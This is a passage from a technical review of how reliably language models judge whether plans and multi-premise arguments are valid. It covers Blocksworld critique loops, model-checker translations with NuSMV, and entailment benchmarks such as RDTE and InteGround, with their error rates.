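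On the 1,000 problems with 3 to 7 blocks, the final score was 79.7% with one verdict per plan, 84.5% with two and 84.6% with five. A tie counted as a rejection, so with two verdicts, one negative verdict was enough to reject a plan. This strict rule did about as well as a majority of five, but it saved few calls (12,200 against 14,000) because the loop ran for more rounds.

Strictness mattered more in tests on mathematical proofs. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting over one model's verdicts barely helped, while rejecting a proof on any single objection helped steadily. Their best method, which also has the model examine the proof in ever smaller parts, cut false acceptance by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini from about 32% to 16% on 300 graded proofs, but raised false rejection from 8% to 14%. The researchers inspected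 20 of these false rejections and found that 10 pointed to critical errors that the human graders had missed.

*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) points out that a majority vote can help only where a model's mistakes vary from one try to the next. In Blocksworld, enough of Gemini's mistakes seem to have varied for voting to help.

### Which errors remain

Bohnet and colleagues report that false rejections were very rare in the Blocksworld loops. The most common error was false acceptance, and these errors accumulated over the rounds.

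The final scores put a rough upper limit on how often Gemini's acceptances were wrong. On Blocksworld with 3 to 5 blocks, 14.5% of the final plans were invalid. Even if Gemini had accepted all of these, only about 14.5% of its acceptances would have been wrong, compared with 41% in GPT-4's loops. With 3 to 7 blocks, Gemini's mistakes still led to 13 fewer solved problems in every 100 than with the perfect checker.

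The published transcripts show that Gemini can reach the right verdict while making errors in its checks. In one, it correctly rejected a plan for picking up a block that had another on top of it, but also claimed that the block was not on the table, where an earlier action had put it. When Gemini approved the final plan in the same loop, its written state listed one block as both clear and not clear. This contradiction did not affect the verdict because no later action depended on that block.

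A transcript from Mystery Blocksworld shows a worse error. Gemini correctly found that a plan failed at its tenth action, but then proposed the same plan again. The second time, it rejected the plan on the grounds that the first action was impossible, although the action it had checked was not the first one in the plan.

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested a similar procedure and scored the verdicts directly. They called the model separately for each action and wrote the rules in ordinary language. On Blocksworld plans of at most five actions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 88.7% to 100%.

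Wu and Liu's results on plans from six other domains were mixed. GPT-4o averaged 80% with a simple request and 82% when checking action by action, while DeepSeek-V3 fell from 92% to 77%. These averages rest on few questions, but they suggest that checking action by action does not always help. The models sometimes judged valid sequences to be invalid. In the wrong answers, Wu and Liu found that models lost track of objects, overlooked side effects (such as a block becoming clear when the one above it moves) and invented preconditions that were not in the rules.

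### How far this overturns the GPT-4 results

Gemini's loops differed from GPT-4's in the model, the wording of the request, the number of examples (16 instead of one) and the use of PDDL instead of ordinary language. To try to separate the effects of some of these differences, Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one solved example and used critique requests from Stechly and colleagues. They presented the Blocksworld problems either in ordinary language or in PDDL.

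| Problems written in | Request to the judge | One attempt | Loop with Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | Fixed answer format | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| Ordinary language | Reasoning in steps, then fixed format | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | Fixed answer format | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL | Reasoning in steps, then fixed format | 39.2% | 65.0% |

Under the conditions closest to the earlier experiments, Gemini ended well below the 55% that GPT-4 had reached, so a newer model alone was not enough to improve the results. PDDL roughly doubled the success rate of first attempts and, together with step-by-step reasoning, made the critiques far more useful. The new procedure and the extra examples accounted for the remaining rise from 65.0% to 85.5%. The comparison had no perfect checker, so it is unclear how much of the trouble with ordinary language came from Gemini's verdicts and how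 much from its ability to write a better plan.

The DeepMind results refute the general claim that a language model cannot improve its plans by judging them, but not the narrower finding that a model judges poorly when the request is loosely worded. The loop that ended at 57.5% is another example of that finding. Bohnet and colleagues did not run GPT-4 with their procedure, and they scored whole loops rather than verdicts on a fixed set of plans, so their work gives no false acceptance rate to compare with the 18.55% that Stechly and colleagues measured.

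Some of the planning results are already obsolete. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solves 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without any critique, although a language model graded those answers. The standard Blocksworld problems are also small, with at most 5 blocks and 16 actions, as *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) points out. That paper's own set has up to 477 blocks. Across eight kinds of planning problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 problems, and the best conventional planning program solved 234.

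Longer plans give a judge more chances to lose track of the state. In *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), models predicted where a simulated agent would end up after a sequence of actions. For sequences of 26 actions or more, Kimi-K2.5 was right in 93% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 77%, and older Llama and Qwen models in 5% to 18%.

### Subgoals without written effects

The procedure works because someone has already written down every action's preconditions and effects. Subgoals in ordinary language usually don't come with this information. For example, "The depot dispatches the vaccine on Wednesday" includes no preconditions and only one effect, that the vaccine has left.

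A judge could follow the procedure perfectly and still accept an insufficient set of subgoals if the PDDL description doesn't say that heat spoils vaccine. In PDDL, anything an action's effects don't mention stays the same, so the judge would copy "the vaccine is usable" from one state to the next until Friday.

Checking each action also helps little if the judge has no reliable account of the current state. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), a critic reviewed every action that an agent proposed. The critic and the agent were the same model, either a version of GPT-4o or of Gemini 2.0. The critic had only the record of the agent's earlier calls and the replies, and could not look up the state. Impossible actions ended 66% of the attempts at solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it.

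Even when a model has the complete rules, judging whether subgoals together achieve a goal requires exploring possibilities as well as following a single plan. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of reasoning in open-weight models. When allowed to reason at length, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 93.1% of questions about whether plans were valid, 56.9% about which states can ever occur, and 6.9% about which actions can ever become possible. Larger models and longer reasoning made models better at checking single steps but helped little with exploring possibilities.

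## GPT-5 judging plans directly and through a model checker, 2025

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues at J.P. Morgan scored individual verdicts, whereas Bohnet and colleagues had mostly scored whole loops of planning and judging. Ramani's team took plans from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems that Kambhampati's group published in 2023, and asked GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 whether each plan was valid. PlanBench also includes the question of what is wrong with an invalid plan, but they left that out.

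Each language model judged plans in two ways. It read the problem and the plan in ordinary language and gave a verdict, and it also translated them into a formal model, which a program called NuSMV checked to produce a verdict.

### Translating a plan for the checker

NuSMV is a model checker, a program that determines whether every possible run of a system has a given property. Its input includes a description of the system, which defines a Kripke structure, K = (S, S₀, R, L). S is the set of states, S₀ is the set of states where a run can start, R is the set of permitted transitions, and L lists the facts true in each state. The property is a formula in linear temporal logic, in which G p means that p is always true and F p means that p is true at some point.

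The translation has four steps, shown here for the vaccine example's plan to load an open truck, drive it to the clinic and unload it.

1. Each fact becomes a variable that is true or false, such as `vaccine_on_truck`, `truck_at_depot` or `usable`.
2. The initial conditions become the variables' starting values. The vaccine and the truck are at the depot, and the vaccine is usable.
3. Each action becomes a set of guarded updates. The action's preconditions are the guard, and its effects are the new values that the variables take if the guard is true.
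4. An extra variable, `stage`, counts through the plan so that the actions happen in order. Loading happens at stage s0, driving at s1 and unloading at s2. At s3 the plan is over.

In NuSMV's language, the update for `usable` could look like this:

```
next(usable) := case
  stage = s1 & truck_at_depot & vaccine_on_truck : FALSE;
  TRUE : usable;
esac;
```

If the truck is about to leave the depot with the vaccine on it, the vaccine will be unusable in the next state. Otherwise, `usable` keeps its value.

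The goal becomes F(`vaccine_at_clinic` & `usable`), which means that at some point the vaccine is at the clinic and usable. NuSMV looks for a run that violates this. In the method that Ramani and colleagues describe, it builds a formula for runs of up to *k* steps:

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬Goal(s₀, …, sₖ)

The formula describes a run that starts correctly, makes only permitted transitions and never achieves the goal. If a solver can make the formula true, the run it finds is a counterexample. The vaccine model has one, because the vaccine is already unusable when it reaches the clinic.

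The model of a plan has only one run, so VAL could check it just as well. Model checkers are more useful where many runs are possible, as with a set of subgoals, but Ramani and colleagues did not test that case.

### Results

The table gives all the published figures and two rows of error rates calculated from them. Precision is the share of accepted plans that are valid, recall is the share of valid plans that the judge accepts, and F1 combines the two. "Unresolved" means NuSMV could not run the model's translation. Ramani and colleagues left these cases out of the scores below that row.

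| | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-5, direct | GPT-4o, checker | GPT-5, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 40.40% | 57.64% | 28.08% | 50.64% |
| Judged invalid | 59.60% | 42.36% | 37.31% | 42.50% |
| Unresolved | 0% | 0% | 34.61% | 6.87% |
| Accuracy | 80.37% | 99.59% | 52.06% | 95.89% |
| Precision | 97.00% | 99.65% | 59.19% | 99.44% |
| Recall | 67.99% | 99.65% | 45.54% | 93.34% |
| F1 | 79.95% | 99.65% | 51.48% | 96.30% |
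| False acceptance (calculated) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 39.7% | 0.7% |
| False rejection (calculated) | 32.0% | 0.4% | 54.5% | 6.7% |
| Time, apparently in seconds per plan | 7.86 | 15.27 | 15.8 | 47.08 |

GPT-5's direct verdicts were almost always right. GPT-4o rarely accepted an invalid plan directly, but it rejected about a third of the valid ones.

Both models did worse through the checker, and the accuracies understate the difference because they omit the unresolved plans. If those count as failures, GPT-5 reached a correct verdict on 89% of all plans and GPT-4o on 34%. Even on the plans that NuSMV could run, GPT-4o scored 52.06%, slightly below the roughly 56% it would have scored by calling them all valid.

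### Why the checker made the verdicts worse

NuSMV applies fixed rules to the model it receives, so the extra errors must come from GPT-5's translations. GPT-5's direct verdicts were wrong on only 0.4% of plans, which left almost no room for a checker to improve them. But translating the plans introduced many new possible mistakes, such as a syntax error, a forgotten effect or a wrong starting value. GPT-5 had one worked example and no chance to repair a model that failed to run.

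Most of GPT-5's additional errors were false rejections, probably because a faulty translation is more likely to make a valid plan fail than to make an invalid one succeed. A plan reaches its goal only if every necessary action works, so one missing effect can make it fail. GPT-4o's translations were too poor for this pattern to hold, and NuSMV passed 40% of the invalid plans it could run.

Huang and colleagues saw the same drop in accuracy when models wrote ordinary Python programs instead of input for a model checker. On 130 questions about which action in a plan would fail first, Qwen3.5-27B was right 93.1% of the time when it reasoned in words and 55.4% when it had to encode the problem in a program. Gemma-4-12B fell from 93.1% to 28.5%. Across all eight kinds of question, Qwen's program computed the right result on only 325 of 1,040 questions, and Qwen answered all 325 correctly. Most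 of the failures the researchers classified were errors in how the program represented or explored the problem.

Translation can still help if a model performs poorly without it and can correct its mistakes. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate planning problems into PDDL, repair the translation using error messages, and pass it to a conventional planning program. On Mystery Blocksworld, this method had a 100% success rate, compared with 33.3% when GPT-5.4 wrote the plans itself.

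Syntax also seems to be becoming less of a problem. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), all of GPT-5.5's translations on several sets of 57 to 59 problems passed VAL's check. The paper separately measures whether the translations match the intended problems, because a translation can pass the check and still describe a different problem.

Ramani and colleagues found that some of the models GPT-5 wrote passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. They don't report how often this happened or give an example, but it could happen with the vaccine plan. If the translation omitted the first line of the update for `usable`, usable vaccine would reach the clinic in the model, and the plan with the open truck would pass NuSMV's check.

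The translation recipe itself is also too lenient. A valid plan has to end with the goal true, but F(goal) only requires the goal to be true at some point, so a plan that delivers the vaccine in the refrigerated van and then takes it away would pass. Requiring the goal to be true at the last stage would fix this.

The guards leave another gap. If an action's preconditions are not met, its guard is false and nothing changes except the stage counter, which still advances. A plan with an impossible action could then pass if its other actions achieved the goal. GPT-5 accepted so few invalid plans that either it avoided these gaps in its own models or the test contained few plans that would expose them.

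Ramani and colleagues still see their findings as support for formal verification, because a direct verdict comes with no guarantee. But NuSMV's guarantee applies to the translated models, and they checked only informally whether these matched the plans.

### What 99.59% accuracy shows

GPT-5's direct score shows that a general language model can judge short, fully described plans almost perfectly. This is a large change from 2023, when GPT-4 approved many of its own invalid plans. GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort, which limits how much it reasons before answering, so it may be able to score higher.

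Ramani and colleagues do not report the number of plans, so it is uncertain how small the error rate is. If there were about 500, GPT-5 made roughly one false acceptance and one false rejection. One false acceptance among about 210 invalid plans is compatible with a true rate of 2% or slightly more.

The problems and their solutions had also been public for about two years, so GPT-5 may have seen some of them in training. That probably doesn't explain its whole score, since GPT-4o also came out after PlanBench and scored only 80.37%. A test on newly written problems would show how much prior exposure mattered.

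Reducing the task to a yes-or-no question made it easier, because a judge that gives the right verdict for the wrong reason, as GPT-4 often did, is still scored as correct. Huang and colleagues found that open-weight models answered about 71% of yes-or-no questions about plans correctly on average, but correctly named the first failing action only 46% of the time. Some of this gap comes from guessing, which is right half the time when yes and no are equally common answers.

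The plans also came from a fixed collection, so GPT-5 was not judging its own work. Its false acceptance rate could be higher for plans it had written and believed to be correct.

The problem description contained every rule GPT-5 needed to judge the plan, so it never had to notice that a rule was missing. This is the most important limitation of the results as evidence of how well models judge whether subgoals together achieve a goal.

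### GPT-5-mini judging GPT-5.4's plans

In a less controlled setting, La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, judge whether plans written in ordinary language agreed with a reference answer. The problems came from PlanBench and Natural Plan, a Google collection of tasks such as scheduling a meeting or arranging a trip through several cities.

To test how stable the verdicts were, they had GPT-5-mini judge the same GPT-5.4 results three times. The table shows the average success rate in the main experiment. The "spread" columns show the difference between the highest and lowest success rates in the repeated judgements.

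| | GPT-5.4 alone: success | Spread | GPT-5.4 with PDDL and a planner: success | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 6.0 points | 90.0% | 10.0 points |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 10.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 6.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3% | 7.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 5.2 | 85.3% | 2.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 12.0 | 81.3% | 8.0 |
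| Trip planning | 5.3% | 2.0 | 3.3% | 6.0 |

The spread averaged 6.8 points for the plans that GPT-5.4 wrote alone and 3.7 points for those from the planning program. It was zero only where GPT-5-mini had judged every plan correct.

In meeting planning, two rounds of judging the same plans gave success rates 12 points apart, so at least 12% of the plans received both a positive and a negative verdict. One of the two verdicts on each of these plans must be wrong, so GPT-5-mini's average error rate over those two rounds was at least 6%. The real rate could be much higher, because verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out in the success rate and because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

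La Malfa and colleagues call this kind of judging difficult and "potentially, ill-posed". They mainly worry that a judge that can't solve the task itself may not recognize a correct solution. Here the judge was a smaller model than the one that wrote the plans.

The reference answers also caused trouble. Some calendar problems have several valid solutions but only one labelled answer, so a judge that compares a plan with the label may reject a valid meeting time. In trip planning, the reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the departure city. A "wrong" verdict here may reflect a disagreement about the rules, which better judging would not resolve.

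Formal planning problems avoid both difficulties because a program can check any plan against the rules without a reference answer. Corrêa and colleagues, for instance, checked every plan in their experiments with the validator VAL.

### Longer plans, unwritten rules and newer models

Huang and colleagues' questions are a harder test of a model's verdicts than the J.P. Morgan test, because they cover 13 planning domains and require the model to locate the fault. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B both scored 93.1%, or nine wrong answers in 130. Huang and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so proprietary ones such as GPT-5.5 may well do better.

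Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, studied whether a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn to check long plans from short ones. They trained small transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. How well the transformers did on the longer plans depended on how the actions change the facts.

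In some domains, every action changes all the facts listed in its effects. For example, a ball can go into a bag only if it isn't already there, and can come out only if it is. To know whether the ball is in the bag after 150 actions, a model can count how often it went in and how often it came out. The transformers learned to do this and remained accurate on the longer plans.

If the rules also allow someone to "add" a ball that is already in the bag, the counts no longer give the answer, and the model has to find the last action that affected the ball. Accuracy fell as the plans grew longer. Sarrof and colleagues tested actions whose effects depend on the current state with a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. Accuracy on the longer plans was no better than chance. Once they rewrote the puzzle with a separate action for each combination of lights,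 the transformers judged long plans perfectly.

The effect of driving the open truck also depends on the state, because it spoils the vaccine only if the vaccine is on board. Such effects are common in everyday plans. But the transformers in this study had to answer immediately after reading the plan. A model that writes out the state after every action, as Gemini did, doesn't have to work out the effects of all the actions at once, so these results don't set a limit for current models that reason at length.

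Judges miss more faults when a task has no written formal rules. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) had models look for unnecessary and missing actions in plans for household tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of these faults, and 93% of the faults it flagged were real. DeepSeek-R1 raised no false alarms but found only 68%. Repeated rounds of judging and revision increased the share of faults found by 5 to 10% on average. Missing the only fault in a plan means wrongly accepting it, so these judges were far less reliable than GPT-5 was on PlanBench. However, an unnecessary action may be harmless, and the overall figures do not separate unnecessary actions from missing ones.

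GPT-5.4, a more recent model, did not help much as a judge in *Prefix Executability* (2026), which tested agents that carry out airline and retail tasks by calling software tools. GPT-5.4 also wrote and executed the plans. Adding it as a verifier raised the executability score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error from −0.018 to 0.030. The checks added about 40,700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and nearly three minutes. Validation helped more consistently on two other collections of tasks, so the benefit seems to depend on the setting.

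Newer models still have trouble with plans in physical scenes, which follow the rules of the ordinary world. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 43.0% of multiple-choice questions about such plans, compared with 37.8% for GPT-5.6 and 32.8% for GPT-4o. Some of the questions test things other than whether a plan is valid, such as what effects an action has, and a model may also fail because it misreads the scene.

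## Judging whether several statements together support a conclusion

GPT-5 was nearly perfect at judging plans with fully stated rules, but arguments in ordinary language usually leave something unsaid, and a judge has to work out whether the gap matters. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) tests how well language models do this. Its dataset, RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), contains about 1,000 short arguments, each with a question, a hypothesis (usually a possible answer to the question) and two or three premises. The judge has to decide whether proving the premises would be enough to prove the hypothesis in that context.

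GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote the arguments for TREEWISE, a program that tries to prove an answer by splitting it into premises. It splits those premises in turn until each remaining one follows from a passage in a source such as Wikipedia. *From Models to Microtheories* (2024) describes this kind of search as a soft version of theorem proving. If the program accepts a bad split, it may try to prove premises that don't establish the answer.

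### Premises compared with subgoals

A planner that refines goals works in much the same way, except that it stops at actions someone can take directly. At each split, the judge receives one parent statement and a few child statements. It must assume the children will turn out true and decide whether the parent would then be true too.

However, unlike a premise, which is a fact to believe, a subgoal is a state that somebody has to bring about. One can prove facts in any order, and proving one never makes another false, but achieving one subgoal can undo another. Suppose the clinic wants its refrigerator defrosted and the vaccine stored in it by Friday. If the nurse stores the vaccine first, defrosting the refrigerator may spoil the vaccine. Subgoals can also compete for resources, as when two villages need the depot's only refrigerated van on the same morning. RDTE doesn't test for these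 problems, so a judge could do well on it and still miss them.

### How the annotators graded the arguments

The grading follows an idea from informal logic, the study of arguments as people make them in ordinary language. In 1977 Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed that a good argument has premises that are relevant, acceptable and sufficient. A premise is relevant if its truth makes a difference to whether the conclusion is true. "Birds have wings" is more relevant to "birds can fly" than "the earth has oxygen", although birds do need oxygen. A premise is acceptable if it is worthy of belief, which the annotators graded as factual accuracy. The premises are sufficient if they provide all the grounds needed to make the conclusion reasonable to believe.

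Weir and colleagues added redundancy. A premise is irrelevant if it makes no difference even on its own, and redundant if it makes no difference once the other premises are there. The annotators graded each property from 1 to 5, using more than 30 written checks to turn particular flaws into limits on the sufficiency score. In outline, the sufficiency scale is:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Complete, with nothing redundant and nothing left implicit |
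| 4 | Slightly redundant, or missing only a fact that a ten-year-old would supply |
| 3 | Coherent but with one significant flaw, such as a false premise or a less obvious missing fact |
| 2 | Two or more such flaws, or a substantial leap in logic |
| 1 | Malformed, nonsensical or in conflict with the conclusion |

Scores of 4 and 5 count as sufficient. The three original vaccine subgoals would score at most 3, since few ten-year-olds know that vaccines spoil in heat.

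The resulting label depends not only on joint sufficiency but also on whether the premises are true and all necessary. In one example from the instructions, the hypothesis is "the Moon and Earth are two objects", and the premises that the Earth is an object and that the Moon is an object earn a 5. Adding the premise that two objects can exert gravitational force on each other lowers the score to 3 because that premise is unnecessary. The argument then counts as insufficient, even though its conclusion still follows. A false premise also limits the score to 3, and a premise that merely restates the conclusion usually limits it to 2. These rules affect the error rates, because a judge that looked only for joint sufficiency would be marked wrong on some arguments it had judged correctly.

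### Relevant premises that leave a gap

One question asks which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The hypothesis is that erosion does, which is the right answer, and the premises are:

- Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider.
- Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape.
- The Grand Canyon is a landscape.

All three premises are true, but none of them connects erosion with the widening. They would still be true if erosion had only deepened the canyon while movements in the earth's crust pulled its sides apart. The annotators gave the argument a 2 for sufficiency because of this gap and because the last premise adds little. A judge with prior knowledge of what erosion did to the Grand Canyon can easily overlook the gap.

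In the other example, the question is which acclaimed director made the mob movies that the actor Frank Vincent appeared in. The hypothesis names Ralph De Vito, but the right answer is Martin Scorsese. The premises are that Vincent appeared in the 2005 film *Remedy*, that he appeared in *The Sopranos* and several mob movies, and that De Vito directed several mob movies. Each premise got full marks for relevance and for adding something new, and together they cover every part of the hypothesis. But they don't establish that De Vito directed the movies Vincent appeared in. The argument would be exactly as strong with Scorsese's name in place of De Vito's, so it cannot show which of the two is the answer. The annotators gave the argument a 3.

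Only 27% of the arguments scored 4 or 5. Gaps were only part of the reason, since 49% of the arguments had at least one premise of doubtful relevance and 36% had a redundant one. Still, a planner that used GPT-4 or ChatGPT to propose splits like these would need a judge to reject about three in four of them.

### How often the judges accepted insufficient arguments

The tests used two groups of questions: 267 arguments answer school science questions from a collection called ARC, and 775 answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. Weir and colleagues report precision (*P*) and recall (*R*), as Ramani and colleagues did for plans, and combine the two in a score that gives more weight to precision, because a false acceptance can send the search down a useless branch:

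F₀.₅ = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

The false rejection rate is 1 − *R*. The false acceptance rate also depends on *p*, the share of arguments that are sufficient. For every 100 arguments, a judge correctly accepts 100*pR*, so it must wrongly accept 100*pR*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Dividing by the number of insufficient arguments gives

*FA* = *pR*(1 − *P*) / (*P*(1 − *p*))

The 27% covers both groups of questions together, so the share in each group could differ, within limits set by the published scores. A judge can accept at most 100% of the arguments, so the share *p* cannot exceed *P*/*R*. For ChatGPT with the rubric and examples, this limit is about 32% in both groups. To average 27% overall, the share must be between about 25% and 32% for HotpotQA and between about 10% and 32% for ARC. The last column for each group in the table assumes 27%. All figures are percentages except F₀.₅,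 which runs from 0 to 100.

| Judge | ARC: precision | Recall | F₀.₅ | Estimated false acceptance | HotpotQA: precision | Recall | F₀.₅ | Estimated false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rubric and examples | 55 | 90 | 59 | 27 | 49 | 74 | 53 | 28 |
| GPT-4, rubric only | 59 | 57 | 58 | 15 | 47 | 60 | 49 | 25 |
| GPT-4, plain question | 40 | 72 | 44 | 40 | 43 | 95 | 48 | 47 |
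| ChatGPT, rubric and examples | 31 | 97 | 36 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 35 | 82 |
| ChatGPT, plain question | 38 | 94 | 43 | 57 | 30 | 79 | 34 | 68 |
| ChatGPT, trained on GPT-4's verdicts | 46 | 58 | 48 | 25 | 52 | 49 | 51 | 17 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-4's verdicts | 68 | 57 | 66 | 10 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 16 |
| Accepting everything (calculated) | 27 | 100 | 32 | 100 | 27 | 100 | 32 | 100 |

No judge reached an F₀.₅ of 70. With the rubric and examples, GPT-4 recognized 90% of the sufficient science arguments, but nearly half of the arguments it accepted were insufficient. Its false acceptance rate was probably between 25% and 37% on HotpotQA and could be anywhere from 8% to 36% on ARC. ChatGPT did barely better than a judge that accepts every argument.

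The table counts an argument as accepted by GPT-4 only if GPT-4 gave it a 5. If a 4 is enough, as it was for the annotators, GPT-4's false acceptance rate rises to nearly 40% in both groups, and its false rejection rate falls to zero on ARC and 14% on HotpotQA. GPT-4 therefore graded more generously than the annotators, although it was instructed to use a "stringent eye" and to give a 5 only rarely.

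This GPT-4 dates from June 2023, so its scores are now history. They are still useful for comparing ways of asking for a verdict.

### Rubrics and small classifiers

The plain question, whether a conclusion "reasonably follows" from the premises, comes from an earlier dataset, BaRDa. Replacing it with the rubric and examples raised GPT-4's F₀.₅ by 15 points on ARC and 5 on HotpotQA. The longer instructions did not help ChatGPT, the weaker model, which gained one point on HotpotQA and lost seven on ARC.

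Part of GPT-4's gain probably comes from learning the annotators' standard rather than from finding more gaps. One example supplied with the plain question argues that animals need water to live because living things need water and an animal needs to breathe. The recommended answer is yes, but RDTE's rules would penalize the irrelevant premise about breathing. On BaRDa's own arguments, the plain question scored an F₀.₅ of 83 against 76 for the rubric with examples, so each set of instructions did best on the dataset it was written for.

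Weir and colleagues had GPT-4 grade about 24,000 further arguments from each group of questions, then used its verdicts to train RoBERTa, a 2019 language model small enough to run cheaply thousands of times. The trained classifier outscored GPT-4 in both groups because it was strict and the score favored precision over recall. It accepted perhaps 10% to 16% of the insufficient arguments but rejected over 40% of the sufficient ones. If precision and recall had counted equally, GPT-4 with examples would have scored higher.

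A strict judge suits a program that can easily propose another split. With the trained classifiers, TREEWISE correctly answered 79.2% of a set of science questions, up from 72.8%, and 51.3% of HotpotQA questions, up from 46.1%.

### What counts as the correct verdict

Two annotators graded each argument, and they agreed on 79% before discussing their differences. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who each passed 27% of the arguments at random would agree on 0.27² + 0.73² ≈ 61% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. RDTE's alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 for two earlier datasets of similar arguments. The earlier projects gave annotators little guidance beyond asking whether the reasoning goes wrong, so detailed rules seem to help. But RDTE's annotators were also four of the paper's authors,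 who had worked out the rules together on shared examples.

An alpha of 0.53 is still moderate. Weir and colleagues attribute the great majority of disagreements to slips, such as forgetting one of the checks. If so, the rules usually do determine a correct verdict, but a single annotator often misses it. If two annotators err independently at the same rate *e*, they disagree on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the arguments. A disagreement rate of 21% then implies that each errs about 12% of the time, so one careful annotator would be right on about 88% of the arguments. With 27% of the arguments valid, GPT-4 with the rubric and examples was right on about 77% of the science arguments and 72% of the HotpotQA ones, compared with 73% for rejecting every argument.

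The verdict is correct only under those rules, though. They let the statements leave out anything a ten-year-old would fill in, a choice that a safety engineer would surely make differently. Blair calls sufficiency a placeholder for whatever standard suits the situation. A planner's designer therefore has to choose a standard before anyone can measure the judge's errors.

Telling a model which standard to use may not be enough. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) collected inferences on which formal logic and everyday judgement disagree. For example, standard formal systems allow "you are obliged to tell the truth or lie" to be concluded from "you are obliged to tell the truth", but most people reject this. Open-weight models trained to reason at length mostly followed formal logic. When told to judge by plausibility, relevance and common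 sense, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models still followed formal logic about as often as everyday judgement. These inferences depend on words such as "or" and "may" rather than on missing premises, so they show only that a model can keep applying one standard when told to use another.

A model's errors are even harder to interpret when only one person has labeled each item. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open-weight models choose which of two arguments was better in logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Logical quality includes whether the premises are enough to justify the conclusion. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, reached a kappa of 0.493 (on a scale similar to alpha's) with the human choices. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows whether a second worker would have agreed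 with the first more closely than Llama did.

### Removing premises from complete sets

In *InteGround*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the grading by starting from sets of evidence that people had already marked as supporting a statement. They removed part of each set at random and asked models whether the rest still entailed the statement. Removing a subgoal from a sound refinement would create the same kind of test.

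The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted an incomplete set, followed by how often it wrongly rejected a complete one. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The last column shows results for a small classifier trained specifically to recognize textual entailment.

| Source of the statements | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Small classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (EntailmentBank) | 65.6% / 2.6% | 32.1% / 14.7% | 20.6% / 12.9% |
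| Claims in Wikipedia (WiCE) | 14.7% / 31.6% | 2.8% / 55.8% | 3.9% / 45.3% |
| HotpotQA | 25.2% / 17.8% | 5.0% / 33.0% | 9.8% / 17.8% |
| Multi-step questions (MuSiQue) | 15.8% / 52.0% | 1.6% / 68.6% | 5.2% / 52.4% |

GPT-4o accepted about two thirds of the incomplete sets of statements about school science, but far fewer of those about obscure people and places. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models fill gaps with facts they have already learned. This would explain the pattern, since a model has learned why summers are sunny but may not have learned who managed a hotel in a particular film. Such gap-filling is a problem for planners because everyday goals mostly depend on common knowledge. More elaborate prompts did not consistently help.

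Some of these acceptances are debatable. One complete set supporting the statement that the northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer includes the fact that a hemisphere of the earth is a kind of place. Without that fact, the set counts as incomplete, but any reader would supply it, and RDTE's rules would probably allow a 4. Other acceptances are clear mistakes, such as when Claude 3 Sonnet and a small Llama model accepted the statement with only the fact that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth as evidence.

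The errors go in the opposite direction when background knowledge is useless. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates arguments from random everyday sentences, such as "if relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus". Models must judge whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given the premises, and logic determines the correct answer. GPT-4o recognized only 56.7% of the statements that followed from the premises, but correctly answered "uncertain" for 92.9% of the unsupported ones. In a later revision of the paper, GPT-5.5 scored 86.9% and 95.6% on the same two measures. Its overall accuracy was 88.8%, while 18 human participants, who answered seven questions each, averaged 73.0%.

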